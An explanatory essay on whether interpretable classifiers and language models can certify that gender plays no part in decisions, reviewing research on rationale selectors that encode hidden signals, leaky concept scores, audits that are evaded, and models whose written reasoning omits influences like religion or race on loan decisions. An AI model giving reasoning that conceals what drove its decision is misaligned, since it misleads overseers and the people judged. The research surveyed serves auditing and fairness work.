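Select-then-predict models, the text classifiers mentioned earlier, have a stage at which auditors can see what information reaches the final choice, which Facebook's redacted tool lacked. A selector marks words in the text, the model blanks out the rest, and a predictor decides from the marked words alone. In a job application, the selector might mark "promoted two years ago", and the predictor might output "interview".

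Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the design in 2016. As Jain and colleagues describe it, the selector gives each word a probability, then uses it to randomly mark the word or leave it unmarked. The selector and predictor are trained together to reduce the predictor's errors, with penalties for marking many words or scattered ones. Training uses no labels showing which words should be marked. Because each word is either marked or not, the feedback is noisy and training is difficult.

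Jain and colleagues therefore train the parts separately. They first train an ordinary classifier on the full documents, then use a standard method, such as one based on the model's attention weights, to score how important each word was to the classifier's predictions. The selector keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a set length. They then train a new classifier on these extracts.

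*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) credits select-then-predict models with a unique advantage, "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected input cannot have contributed to the prediction. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, repeat the claim. To see how far it holds, write x for the document, s(x) for the pattern of marks and p for the predictor. The system computes

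answer = p(s(x), marked words of x)

If the selected words stay fixed, changing any other word cannot change the answer. But the selection depends on the whole document, so an unselected word can still change the answer by changing which words are selected, as "Iran" did in Jacovi and Goldberg's film review example. The certificate therefore holds for the predictor but not for the whole system.

### An answer hidden in the pattern of marks

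*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) tested a method called L2X on images of handwritten digits. The selector could pass only one of each image's 784 pixels to the predictor, yet the predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. The shade of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits, so the predictor was relying on the pixel's position. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

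Jethani and colleagues prove that training the two parts together rewards this behaviour. Their first lemma shows that the best-scoring system selects at most one feature if the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training penalty rises with every feature selected. With D features, there are D + 1 patterns that mark one feature or none, so the selector can reserve a different feature for each class, and the predictor can learn which class each feature stands for. This system makes no mistakes, so marking a second feature would add to the penalty without improving the predictions. The digit images allow 785 such patterns, and only ten are needed. If the input leaves the class uncertain, the selector can use further patterns to encode class probabilities.

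The lemma describes the best possible score, which real training may not reach. It still matters for an exclusion claim because it shows how much information the pattern of selected positions can carry. If the selector picks one word from a 200-word application, that word's position can carry up to about 7.6 bits, while an applicant's sex takes only one bit. Removing the gaps between selected words would hide their positions, but the selector could still encode information in which words it selects.

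Liu and colleagues looked for meaningless signals in text. In one example, which they describe as cherry-picked, the selector marked only a full stop in a favourable beer review, and the predictor classified the review as favourable from that alone. They also trained a selector to mark about 10% of each review, without regard to accuracy. A predictor trained on these extracts classified about 95% of its training reviews correctly, whereas a classifier trained on full reviews was correct on only about 58% of the same extracts. The extracts therefore contained little real opinion. But the predictor did not do as well on new reviews, so the experiment shows that predictors readily learn meaningless patterns but does not show that this selector and predictor had developed a working code.

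As a remedy, Liu and colleagues add an attacker that searches each review for words that would push the predictor towards the wrong answer. They then train the predictor to treat those words as uninformative. This can train the predictor to ignore full stops, but the selector can still read the whole review.

### A deciding word that stays unmarked

An inspector would probably notice an explanation as odd as a single pixel or full stop. Jethani and colleagues' second lemma is a more serious problem for exclusion claims because it applies to explanations that look sensible.

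Suppose a company trains a system on past decisions by managers who rejected women with a career gap of more than a year and men without a promotion in the last five years. The selector reads the whole application, including gender. It marks the career gap for women and the last promotion for men, and the predictor applies the matching rule to the fact it receives. If a woman and a man both have a 14-month gap and a promotion two years ago, the system rejects her, citing "14-month career gap", and accepts him, citing "promoted two years ago". The selector never marks gender, although the outcomes differ only because of gender.

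Jethani and colleagues call a feature like gender in this example a control flow feature, because it determines which other features matter. Their lemma covers labels that follow a tree of such branches, each ending in a different set of features. For such labels, the lemma shows that the best-scoring jointly trained system leaves out every feature that matters only for choosing the branch. The predictor can already infer the branch from which features it receives, so marking the branching feature as well would add a penalty without improving accuracy. In the example, training favors a selector that omits gender, because its choice between gap and promotion already reveals gender.

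Comparing outcomes may not reveal this. Suppose 60% of each sex have no long gap, 60% have a recent promotion, and the two facts are unrelated. The system then accepts 60% of both women and men, yet changing the gender entry would change the decision for 48% of applicants. Searching the explanations for words such as "woman" or "she" would also find nothing. But an auditor who compared women's explanations with men's would see the problem at once, because only women's explanations mention gaps.

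Jethani and colleagues give a medical example. When a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death, while a chest X-ray may be more useful if the level is normal. A system that marks only the relevant scan hides the role of the blood test. In experiments on three artificial datasets, where the sign of one feature determined which formula produced the label, jointly trained methods marked that feature in only 24% to 62% of cases. According to the lemma, they should never mark it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete training and, in L2X, to the requirement to select a fixed number of features, which sometimes left room for an extra one.

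A branching feature can also disappear from some explanations and remain in others. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of hot chocolate in cold weather and iced drinks in warm weather. A selector can mark the temperature on cold days and blank it out on warm ones, and the predictor learns that a blank means warm. In the same way, a selector could mark "male" in men's applications and nothing about gender in women's. A woman's explanation would then omit her gender, but the predictor could still infer it from the omission. Ellinson and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often such a system misreports which features matter, and the misreporting rates in their experiments were often close to that limit.

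### Training the predictor on random selections

These codes work because the predictor learns what the selector's choices mean. REAL-X, a method by Jethani and colleagues, prevents this by training the predictor on randomly masked inputs, keeping each feature with probability one half. These masks contain no information about the label, so the predictor learns to predict the label only from the visible values. The selector must then find features that lead this predictor to the right answer. On the three artificial datasets, REAL-X selected the branching feature every time.

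They also built an independent evaluator, EVAL-X, which learns from random masks in the same way. An auditor gives EVAL-X the selected features and checks whether it can still predict the label. The table gives the results for handwritten digits. INVASE and BASE-X are other methods that train the selector and predictor together.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
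|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to chance, so the single pixels meant almost nothing to a reader who didn't know the code. REAL-X has an advantage on this test because its predictor and the evaluator learn in the same way. Two radiologists provided more independent support. They ranked the four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays, shown in no fixed order, and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best.

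REAL-X helps support claims about reasoning because its predictor uses the content of the selected words, not information encoded in which words were selected. It does not stop the selector from using gender. At best, it exposes that use by rewarding the selector for including words that indicate gender when gender matters, but this fails when explanations must be very short.

An example from *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) shows why. It uses three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label matches a 90% of the time, and if c is 0, it matches b 90% of the time. In the hiring case, a and b would be the career gap and the promotion, and c would be gender. Someone who sees only a can guess the label correctly 70% of the time, while c alone is no help. A selector that may mark only one coin therefore does best to mark a when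 c is 1 and b when c is 0, so it uses c without ever marking it. Without being given this rule, the predictor repeats the marked value and is right 90% of the time.

Puli and colleagues ran REAL-X with a limit of one feature on simulated data of this kind, and its selections followed the hidden rule on at least 80% of inputs. In an image task with a limit of one patch, its selections followed the rule on every image. An honest predictor therefore does not stop a selector from using gender to decide which single reason to pass on.

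Ellinson and colleagues object on practical grounds that REAL-X's predictor must handle every possible selection, and the number of selections doubles with each added feature. Their method trains the selector and predictor together but replaces removed values with random draws from the data instead of blanks, so the predictor cannot easily detect which values were removed. They found no leakage in their experiments, although a predictor could in principle learn to recognise unlikely combinations of values.

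However, their method also weakens the original certificate. To make training smooth, it does not remove features outright but gives each a weight m between 0 and 1 and passes on

m × true value + (1 − m) × random value

Unless a gender entry's weight is exactly zero, even the predictor receives some information about gender, though a weight of 0.05 makes that signal faint.

### Looking for hidden selection afterwards

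An auditor who cannot choose how a system learns might still test it with EVAL-X, treating a sharp fall in accuracy as evidence of a code. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how to evade this test. They had a classifier label film reviews, then built each explanation from the label alone, choosing the words in the review that were most typical of that label. The explanations passed the test although they reflected nothing about how the classifier had reached its decision. The classifier was right about 92.5% of the reviews. EVAL-X was right about 83.7% when given ten words and 92.4% when given a hundred, both within the ten-point drop the researchers allowed before calling an explanation a code.

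Testing the unselected words is no better. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) warned that nothing usually controls the information left outside the selection, and added an adversary to ensure that the selector leaves out nothing useful. But in the coin example, the unselected inputs are c and the coin that does not matter. Even together, they carry no information about the label, so an adversary could not detect the problem. Puli and colleagues prove that two existing evaluations based on unselected inputs give this deceptive selection their best possible score.

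Their own test addresses the selection directly. They say that an explanation encodes when, even after a reader knows the values of the marked words, the fact that the selector marked those words reveals more about the label. They measure the excess as

I(label; selector chose these words | values of these words)

averaged over the explanations, and subtract a multiple of it from the EVAL-X score. EVAL-X alone can prefer a deceptive selection to an honest but less informative one. Puli and colleagues prove that, with a large enough penalty, the corrected score ranks the honest one higher.

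They tried the test on Llama 3, a language model, using invented comments such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow". A second sentence either ended the comment or told the reader to swap the two adjectives. They asked the model to judge the movie and to select every word it had relied on. In over 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the movie but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

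If the measure is zero, the explanation contains every predictive input that shaped it. This is close to what an exclusion claim needs, but it does not cover inputs that shaped the explanation without being predictive. Suppose that gender is unrelated to job performance, career gaps and promotions, and that the selector still marks career gaps for women and promotions for men. Measured against actual job performance, the choice of words adds no information, so the measure is zero even though gender determines which fact counts. An auditor can detect this use of gender by measuring against the system's own decisions, because the same career gap leads to different decisions for a woman and a man. Puli and colleagues allow either choice, but only measuring against the system's decisions is suitable for certifying non-use.

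### What separate training and redaction restore

Jain and colleagues train the selector and the predictor separately, so the selector cannot adapt to the predictor. But the predictor still trains on the selector's extracts, so it can learn that an extract about a career gap usually comes from a woman's application. REAL-X avoids this because its predictor never learns from the selector's choices.

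Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, also train the selector and predictor separately, using a genetic search that repeatedly varies candidate models and keeps the better ones. This is meant to avoid interlocking, in which the predictor adapts to a poor selection and training no longer improves the selector. Avoiding interlocking may produce better explanations, but it does not limit what the selector reads.

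Redacting the gender entry before selection prevents it from directly affecting the decision, whatever the selector has learned. Of the repairs discussed here, only redaction restores the claim that the whole system excludes that entry. But a selector that can infer gender from proxies such as a first name or a pronoun can still use that inference to choose between gaps and promotions.

### Separating gendered words from useful ones

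He, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions*, studied text in which gender and useful information are hard to separate. They used 393,423 short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions, to train a classifier that names a person's profession. Ordinary selection did nothing to hide gender. A gender classifier scored 0.98 on the full biographies and 0.98 on the words selected for predicting the profession. (The score is F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy and has a maximum of 1.)

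Their method uses two select-then-predict models. The first learns to predict gender, and its selections identify the words that reveal it. The researchers then freeze this model and train the second to predict the profession. They measure a word's importance to each model as

−log(1 − probability of selecting the word)

The second model incurs a penalty for relying on any word whose importance for gender exceeds a chosen threshold, so the selector tends to switch to other words. In one example, the selector drops "professor", which often predicts gender, and relies on "NYU" and "teaches" instead.

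The table compares the results with those of methods that try to remove gender from a model's internal representations. The last column gives the typical difference, across professions, between how often the system correctly identifies a woman's profession and a man's.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender F1 | Gap in recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, no correction | 81.3% | 0.98 | 18.4 points |
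| Adversarial training | 36.1% | 0.36 | 5.7 points |
| Iterative null-space projection | 75.2% | not reported | 9.5 points |
| Corrected word embeddings | 23.6% | 0.91 | 17.9 points |
| He and colleagues | 79.6% | 0.38 | 5.4 points |

This is a good trade for someone who wants fairer predictions, since the gap falls by more than two-thirds and accuracy by less than two points. It is much weaker evidence that the decisions did not use gender. He and colleagues measured the remaining gender information with a classifier trained beforehand. A classifier trained on the new extracts might recover more, especially if the selector's choices had become informative about gender. The low score may also mean that the old classifier was failing on unfamiliar text. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer scores 0.33 if F1 is averaged over two groups of equal size.

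The remaining gap in recognition is evidence of leakage, since the predictor can treat women and men in the same profession differently only if the selected words carry some information about gender. The extracts contain about 65% of the words, so they could easily include such information. The selector can still use a pronoun to decide which facts to pass on.

He and colleagues aimed to limit the use of gender rather than exclude it completely. They argue that a system should use sensitive information fairly, ignoring it when it is useless and using as little as possible when the task needs it. In the sentence "He is a congressman and he is good at singing", removing every gendered word, including "congressman", could lead a classifier to call the man a singer. Their method can also apply stricter limits. The lowest threshold bans every word that the gender model flags, which reduces accuracy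 somewhat. Even then, the certificate would cover only the flagged words, showing that the predictor received none of them, and it would depend on how well the gender model had identified gendered words.

They also report good scores for whether the selected words were necessary and sufficient for the prediction. These scores add little assurance. Hsia and colleagues raised a standard necessity score on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 by changing how the model responded to partial texts, without changing its predictions on whole reviews.

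*INTERFAIR* (Majumder, He and McAuley, 2022) let people correct the word selections. Ten participants worked through 500 biographies, seeing the predicted profession and how strongly each word counted towards profession and gender. They could write comments such as "Angela Lindvall is a woman's name", which a language model converted into instructions to raise or lower the gender scores of particular words. The system then updated its selection. The underlying model did not learn from the comments, so a correction to one biography had no effect on the next.

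When participants could not change the predicted profession, the gender score fell from 0.38 to 0.30, with accuracy unchanged at 80.1%. When they could also change predictions that seemed wrong, accuracy rose to 85.2% and the gender score was 0.33. Some of the accuracy gain may come from participants supplying the right answer. Participants can remove a gendered word that the algorithm missed, but they cannot tell from one biography whether the selector would have chosen different words for a man. They have also read the person's name and pronouns, so once they can change the answer, gender can affect the decision without going through the selected words.

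## Image classifiers that decide from named concepts

A photograph has no entry for gender that an engineer could delete, so redaction is much harder for pictures than for application forms. Concept bottleneck models seem to offer another way to keep gender out of a decision. One part of the model, the concept scorer, rates the picture on a fixed list of concepts, such as "kettle", "shovel" and "piano". A second part, usually a single layer that computes weighted sums, decides from those scores alone. With x for the picture, g for the scorer and f for the predictor,

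answer = f(g(x))

If no concept on the list names gender, f seems to receive no information about whether the picture shows a man or a woman. The scorer rates every concept for every picture, so the design also appears to prevent the problem that undermined the text classifiers, whose selectors could signal information through their choice of words.

People can also correct the scores. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez describe a picture that scores 0.9 for "carnivore", 0.9 for "two-legged" and 0.8 for "claws". The model classifies it as a T. rex, but if a supervisor sets "two-legged" to 0, the answer changes to "cat".

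### How a score carries more than its concept

Concept scores between 0 and 1 are called soft concepts. Havasi and colleagues describe a scorer that recognises a cat and rates "fur" slightly above "tail", then does the reverse for a dog. A predictor can tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores, even though both animals have fur and a tail. Scores can leak gender in the same way. Suppose "kitchen" always scores 0.92 when a woman is standing in the kitchen and 0.88 when a man is. Both scores indicate a kitchen, but a predictor can also use them to determine the person's gender.

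Training often rewards such signals. When engineers train the scorer and the predictor jointly, they minimise

λ × concept error + label error

and a small λ makes correct labels matter more than correct concepts. Havasi and colleagues trained models on a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. With λ at 1, the model got every concept right in 47.7% of test pictures and the species right in 75.4%. With λ at 0.01, it got every concept right in only 0.1% of pictures but the species right in 82.1%. The scores had become worse descriptions of the birds and better clues to their species.

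Hard concepts avoid much of this. The model reduces each score to yes or no, and engineers train the predictor separately on concept labels supplied with the data. In the kitchen example, both scores become "yes" and the difference disappears. A standard hard model identified 79.5% of the birds correctly. An improved version, which also uses earlier concepts when it predicts the next one, reached 81.7%. The loss in accuracy was therefore small, but these 112 concepts were enough to determine the species, which is unusual.

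Yes-or-no answers support an exclusion claim better, but they don't guarantee it. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that hard (yes-or-no) concepts can also leak, though less. A detector's mistakes can also depend on gender. If it wrongly reports a kitchen in half the pictures of women standing in front of plain tiles, but never in such pictures of men, the answer "yes" carries information about gender. A predictor trained on correct labels has not learned to exploit such mistakes, but they still change its decisions.

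### Photographs of 200 activities

In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), Tong, Salaun and colleagues tested how well a concept bottleneck keeps gender out of a classifier's answers. They used ImSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with what is happening and who is doing it. They kept pictures whose labels described the person with a word such as "man", "boy", "woman" or "girl", and limited the set to the 200 most common activities. This left 20,792 pictures, of which 51.9% showed men. Individual activities were less balanced, and on average 61.5% of an activity's pictures showed the same gender.

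The researchers generated concepts by prompting GPT-3, a language model, with questions such as what people most commonly see around each activity. They discarded concepts that were long, repetitive, too close to the name of an activity or rarely visible in the pictures. Most of those left were objects or places. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, then scored how well each concept matched each picture. The researchers trained only the final layer, which predicts the activity from the scores.

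Some activities appear more often with men and others with women, so even perfect answers would reveal something about gender. Tong and colleagues therefore measured bias amplification, the extra information about gender in a model's answers. They first tested how accurately they could predict gender from the activities the model named. They then randomly changed enough of the true activity labels to match the model's error rate, and tested how accurately they could predict gender from the altered labels. Bias amplification is the first accuracy minus the second. If gender could be predicted with 70% accuracy from the model's answers and 62% from the altered labels, bias amplification would be 8 points.

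The concept model classified the activity correctly 41.51% of the time, with a bias amplification of 8.19%. An unrestricted network, which received CLIP's numerical summary of the picture instead of concept scores, had 44.10% accuracy and 8.68% amplification. CLIP without training on these activities had lower accuracy, at 30.74%, but also lower amplification, at 7.12%. Requiring every decision to go through named concepts therefore removed only about a twentieth of the unrestricted network's bias amplification.

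CLIP could not have learned to encode extra information in the scores for the predictor, because it was never trained on the activity labels. The scores already contained information about gender. Tong and colleagues describe the concept layer as translating CLIP's summary of the picture into another space. Each score measures how closely the summary matches one concept, so enough scores can determine almost the whole summary, including any information about the person's gender.

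Bias amplification alone does not prove that this happened. If women appear in kitchens more often than men, a "kitchen" score that reflects only the setting could also lead a model to label too many women as cooking. Zero amplification would not prove that the model did not use gender either, since its answers could still reveal as much about gender as the true activities do.

### Why deleting gendered concepts failed

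Tong and colleagues produced better evidence when they tried to delete the concepts that revealed gender. They identified these concepts by training the concept model to predict gender instead of activity and looking for the largest weights. Some were obvious, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but probably no one inspecting the list would have flagged others, such as "clay", "a mat" and "a goal". As an alternative, they asked a language model to rate the concepts for bias and deleted the 46 with the highest ratings.

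When they retrained the model without the deleted concepts, its bias did not fall. They suggest that the new weights leaked gender through a different combination of the remaining scores. This is the same redundant encoding that defeated Facebook's redacted advertising tool, but here the designers had chosen which features the system could use.

The researchers then returned to the original model and set the scores of the unwanted concepts to zero only when it classified new pictures. Bias amplification fell by 0.5 points when they chose 50 concepts by their weights and by 0.3 points when they used the language model's ratings. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points. This probably worked better because the original weights had developed while the gendered concepts were still available, so the model had not learned to replace them. A company that certified such a model and later retrained it on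 new pictures could therefore lose this improvement, even without restoring any gendered concepts.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, also warn that the remaining concepts may carry signals from deleted ones. They change the training data before retraining. Suppose that a model identifies waterbirds partly by the water behind them. Their method scores every picture for the unwanted background, then shuffles the labels among the pictures and trains a classifier to tell shuffled pairings of score and label from real ones. If the classifier gives a pairing a probability η of being shuffled, the picture receives the weight

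η / (1 − η)

A waterbird on grass is rare in the real data, so it counts for more than a waterbird on a beach. The method also alters pictures that show the usual pairing, for instance by adding an image of bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water. Accuracy improved by up to 26% for the group on which the model was least accurate.

Unlike deletion alone, this reduces the model's incentive to use the background, but the scores can still carry information about it. The method also needs a score for whatever the user wants to remove. If a concept list has nothing related to gender, an expert has nothing to mark as unwanted, even though such a list looks the safest.

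### Fewer scores and an adversary

Someone who reads only the largest concept contributions can miss what decided a classifier's answer. For one photograph of somebody frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the answer of the sparse concept model, which uses few non-zero weights. The largest contributions made sense, including "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". But when Tong and colleagues kept only the top 25, the answer changed from "frying" to "cooking". The other 307 contributions were individually small and hard to interpret, but together they were about as large as the top eight.

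The researchers therefore tried a top-k filter, which keeps each picture's k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. With k at 30, accuracy was 37.5%, compared with about 12% when they instead made the weights so sparse that an average of 31 concepts contributed. They also tried adversarial training, with an adversary that predicts gender from the model's answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
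|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 30.74% | 7.12% |
| Unrestricted network | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Unrestricted network, adversarial training | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Sparse concept model | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Sparse concept model, adversarial training | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| Top-k concept model | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| Top-k concept model, adversarial training | 42.69% | 6.29% |

Tong and colleagues report that their best model reduces bias by 28% and loses 1.4 points of accuracy. The 28% is relative to an unrestricted network without adversarial training. When both models have adversarial training, the concept model's advantage is about 13%, so much of the improvement came from adversarial training, which does not need concepts. The filter is still useful because it improved both accuracy and fairness over the sparse model without gender labels.

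The filter can also pass information through its choice of which concepts to keep, a channel that a fixed list had seemed to close. Choosing 30 concepts from 1,000 can convey up to about 190 bits. All these models amplified bias by at least 6 points, so none of the results supports a claim that gender played no part.

### Measuring leakage in the scores

Bias amplification examines only a model's answers. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, examine the concept scores directly. They ask how much a score reveals about the label beyond what the true concept would reveal. With ĉ for the model's score, c for the true value of the concept and y for the label, their leakage score for one concept is

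max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where dividing by H(y) keeps the result between 0 and 1. They average this over all the concepts. A companion score compares each pair of concepts in a similar way, to detect whether the score for "fur" has begun to carry information about "tail".

These measures can expose leakage that ordinary tests miss. In one experiment with pictures of simple shapes, two models recognised every concept correctly and performed almost equally well on the task. Parisini and colleagues then gave each model's predictor the true concepts instead of the model's own concept scores. One predictor did as well as a predictor trained on true concepts, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate because it relied on extra information in the concept scores. The leakage measures identified the worse model and were close to zero for hard models.

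But a low leakage score says little about gender, which is neither the label nor a concept on the list. An auditor could put gender in place of y, but averaging over single concepts would still miss a signal spread thinly across hundreds of them. The measure that Makonnen and colleagues propose is better suited to this, because it considers all the scores together. With A for gender in place of their label, it becomes

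I(A; ĉ | c)

which is what the scores reveal about gender to someone who already knows the true concepts. To estimate it, an auditor trains one classifier to predict gender from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores, and compares their errors. The result depends on how good the classifiers are. In tests on artificial data, Makonnen and colleagues sometimes obtained negative estimates, which are impossible for the true quantity.

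Even a perfect estimate would leave out I(A; c), the information that accurate concepts carry about gender, for example because more men than women wear neckties. A model with no leakage can therefore still reveal a great deal about gender through such proxies.

### Asking for the concept and nothing else

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. Standard training requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but does not prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, the score for "kitchen" could encode the entire photograph and still meet the requirement.

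Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a part that predicts each score from the true concept, and penalises the model when the actual score differs. The penalty is meant to reduce

I(z; x | c)

to zero, where z is the score, x the picture and c the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this pulls the score towards 3 in every picture where the concept is present and towards −3 in every other picture. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Training then balances three aims: predicting the label, predicting the concepts and keeping the scores close to their targets.

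If the penalty worked perfectly, leakage would vanish and only proxies would remain. Some leakage is likely to survive, but the noise limits how much a predictor can exploit it. Suppose the score for "kitchen" averages 3.1 when the picture shows a woman and 2.9 when it shows a man. Without noise, a predictor could tell the two apart every time. With noise, the largest gap between men and women that it could create from that score is about 8 percentage points. But if 100 concepts each had the same difference, with independent noise, the gap could reach 68 points. An auditor therefore has to test all the scores together and check that noise is still added after training.

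The penalty also requires the true value of every concept for every training picture. The concept model for ImSitu had no such labels because its designers used CLIP to avoid the cost of collecting them. Engineers who build concept models this way cannot apply the penalty in its current form.

### The case for leaving some leakage in

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) criticises efforts to eliminate leakage, because real concept lists are usually incomplete. A classifier whose list lacks "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles unless information about scales reaches the predictor some other way. Eliminating leakage can therefore make a model too inaccurate to use.

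Espinosa Zarlenga proposes to permit what the paper calls benign leakage. It divides the concept scores into a part that represents the named concepts and a remainder, R, which must meet two conditions. Sufficiency requires R to contain everything in the picture that helps to predict the label and that the concepts miss:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation requires the useful information about each named concept to stay in that concept's own part, so that correcting the concept has the intended effect. Engineers can encourage both localisation and effective correction by training the model to predict the label accurately when all the named concepts have their true values.

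On the bird photographs, a leaky model with only 22 named concepts and 500 additional, unnamed numbers identified the species correctly 73.31% of the time, compared with 47.61% for a model designed to prevent leakage. The two recognised the named concepts almost equally well. For a typical species, about four of the five concepts with the largest weights were the same in both models, which is nearly as many as two training runs of the non-leaky design shared. Correcting concepts also helped the leaky model more. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation from an accurate model is worth more than an equally partial one from an inaccurate model.

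The argument about corrections has since weakened. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that localisation and near-perfect sufficiency do not guarantee that correcting a concept improves the answer. They trained leaky bird classifiers by the recommended method and corrected 50 concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 helped slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model did worse at some point than it had with no corrections. An extra penalty for harmful steps reduced this to 51.4%. The harm was usually small, so a supervisor can still benefit from a leaky model, though an individual correction may make the answer worse.

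### Whether the defence covers exclusion claims

Even if every correction helped, the defence would not extend to exclusion claims, because sufficiency can require the leakage that a non-use certificate must rule out. Suppose the ImSitu labellers tended to write "cooking" for a woman at a stove and "frying" for a man at the same stove. Gender would then help to predict the label even when all the named concepts were known. Since R must keep everything in the picture that helps to predict the label, it would have to carry information about gender. This leakage would be benign by definition, and the model would reproduce the labellers' prejudice more accurately than a model without leakage.

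Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that models which learn from misleading correlations may violate fairness and privacy, but sets this risk aside because it affects neural networks in general. That is reasonable in a debate about whether concept models are accurate and easy to correct, but it does not help a company that chose a concept model because the list of concepts was supposed to keep gender out of the model's decisions.

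If all the leaked information is in 500 known numbers, an auditor can test those numbers for gender. This is an advantage over leakage scattered through the concept scores, but the certificate would then depend entirely on the test, and the names of the concepts would contribute nothing to it.

Havasi and colleagues offer a more useful compromise. They put the missing information in a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts, which the user can switch off. When the channel is off, the model estimates the unnamed concepts from the named ones instead of from the picture. A hospital could leave the channel on when accuracy matters most, and an employer could switch it off for decisions it has to certify.

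With the side channel off, an auditor can feasibly check a short list of hard concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts allow only 1,024 combinations, which the auditor can treat like the cells that Jovanović and colleagues counted. The employer's classifier would probably lose accuracy, as the bird classifier without leakage did. The certificate would limit the difference between groups but would not show that gender had no effect on an individual decision, because the concept scores are still computed from a photograph of the person.

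## Language models that write out reasons before deciding

A concept classifier can pass on only its scores for a fixed list of concepts, but a language model can write anything. A bank might give the model the woman's whole file and ask it to discuss the application before ending with "approve" or "reject". Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. A chain of thought is not an explanation bottleneck, because the model can still see the whole file when it answers.

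A model's answer depends on its written reasoning more in some tasks than in others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that on easy tasks the answer often did not depend on the chain of thought, and that it began to depend on it only as the model approached the limit of its competence. The paper warns that when the answer doesn't depend on the chain, a chain that shows no problem may hide shortcuts that nobody is monitoring. Many loan applications are probably easy in this sense, since a capable model could settle on an answer while still reading the file.

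### Decisions that change for unstated reasons

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for influences that models do not mention. They had seven models, all released in 2025, screen 1,336 résumés and decide on 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. For each task, another language model read 30 sample files and proposed concepts that might sway a decision, such as gender, religion or tone. A second model wrote two versions of each file that were meant to differ in only one concept. The tested model reasoned in writing about each version and then decided, and a third model judged whether the reasoning cited the concept as a justification.

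They call a concept an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions. The first is influence. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the concept, and c the number in which it accepts only the version without it. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. Its usual statistic is

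χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and the effect size is (b − c) divided by the number of pairs. Because they tested many concepts, the researchers divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of concepts. The second condition is silence: in the pairs where the decision changed, the reasoning cites the concept no more than 30% of the time. Repeating a fact from the file does not count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does.

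The search found 52 such biases, with effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and an average of 3.4. Several come from different tests of the same underlying preference, such as one that changes names and another that changes pronouns. The researchers tallied the direction of the effects in six models, where every gender effect favoured women and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, without judging whether it is unfair.

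In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when one sentence identified them as members of a minority religion instead of the majority one. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one published pair, the model rejected one version, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same ratio. The table shows this example and two others.

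| Model and task | What changed | Effect | How often the reasoning cited it | The same fact in the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Majority or minority religion | 3.7 points | 12.4% | Debt ratio: an insurmountable concern, or outweighed by good credit |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | "Caucasian" or "African American" | 6.0 points | 1.7% | A janitor's income of $156,564: a sign of possible fraud, or a strong income |
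| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Male or female name and pronouns | 4.3 points | 10.9% | A test score of 1130: a significant hurdle, or perhaps a poor guide to ability |

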